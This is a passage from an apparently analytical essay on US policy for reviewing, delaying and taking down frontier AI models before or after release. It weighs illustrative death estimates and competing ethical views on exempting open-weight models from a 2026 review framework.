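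**A 60-day delay.** The law requires laboratories to wait 60 days while officials test each of the most capable models. The absolutist sees this as a 60-day ban on publishing. Even a short delay can defeat the purpose of publishing, as when a newspaper has to hold a story about a candidate until after the election. Delay harms AI laboratories less, but a rival may catch up within a few months.

If a six-month order leads to 120 deaths, each delay leads to about 40. Suppose one covered model a year is as dangerous as the biological one, and the tests identify it nine times in ten, after which officials block it for six months. This saves 11,250 lives a year on average, or about 11,140 after subtracting the deaths caused by the six-month order. Ignoring false alarms, the rule does more good than harm as long as it covers fewer than about 280 models a year. It would exceed that limit if it covered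 every small model that students upload.

The threshold constraint gives different answers depending on whether it applies to each delay or to the policy as a whole. If the rule covers 50 models, each delay removes on average only a 0.02 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the state may not delay any of them. The whole policy removes about a 1.1 per cent chance a year, which is enough to justify it. Judging the whole policy seems better, because officials cannot know which model is above the threshold until they have tested it. Delays would be easier still to justify if their threshold were lower than the one for bans.

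**A takedown.** Officials discover the danger a week after release and order repositories to remove the file, but people have already copied it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a ban on downloadable weights as nearly impossible to enforce, and the plastic pistol's 100,000 downloads support that. But if the takedown stopped only 2 per cent of the misuse over the next six months, it would still prevent 500 expected deaths, more than the 120 it would cause. People who weigh harms against benefits should therefore order it. The threshold constraint forbids it, because the takedown removes only a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe. The constraint thus protects the model more on the day after its release than on the day before, which is odd.

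The calculation covers an order for repositories to remove a model. To make users delete their copies, police would have to search private computers, which would restrict liberty far more and mostly catch people who meant no harm. The order's effect also depends on how quickly repositories act. Removing an 810-gigabyte file within an hour may stop most copying, but a small model could be on thousands of laptops by then.

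### Exempting open models from review

The exemption in the August framework seems backwards. Open models need a review before release more than closed ones do, because they can't be recalled afterward.

The absolutist has the simplest defence of the exemption for open models. If releasing weights is publishing and hosting a model is running a service, the state may inspect the service but must leave the publisher alone. However, an absolute constraint forbids the state to order a review, not to request one, and the administration called its review voluntary. An absolutist who relies on this defence therefore has to agree with the Center for American Progress that laboratories cannot safely refuse. She also cannot accept an exemption for American developers only, which is what Ramkumar's sources described, because a right to publish doesn't depend on where the publisher is based. A threshold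 constraint supports the exemption less well, since it protects models below the threshold rather than all open models.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. For people who weigh the freedom to publish against the risks, this is a weak argument for the exemption, because the review applies only to models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and weaker open models would escape it anyway. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model reaches that level, which is when officials would most want to look at it.

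Competition is a better argument. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese rivals. A voluntary American review cannot cover Moonshot, so it would slow only American open developers while equally capable Chinese weights went online. Under plain weighing, officials can count both the lost competition and the damage to American firms. On the third view, they may count how little harm a review would prevent, but not a wish to help the home industry. On either view, the argument is much stronger against a long compulsory delay than against 30 days of access that a developer can decline. Officials could also help small developers by paying for the tests and publishing the rules, without exempting the most capable open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,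 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received.

If weights are tools, the exemption is hardest to defend on safety grounds, because it applies the lighter rule to models that nobody can withdraw after release. It could still be lawful as industrial policy, since on this view ordinary economic reasons are enough.

Axios describes the framework's wording more narrowly than the other reports do, saying that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". All five views could accept most of that, since officials can do little about published weights except order takedowns. Read literally, this wording would also let officials ask for an open model before its release, while the developer can still change its mind.
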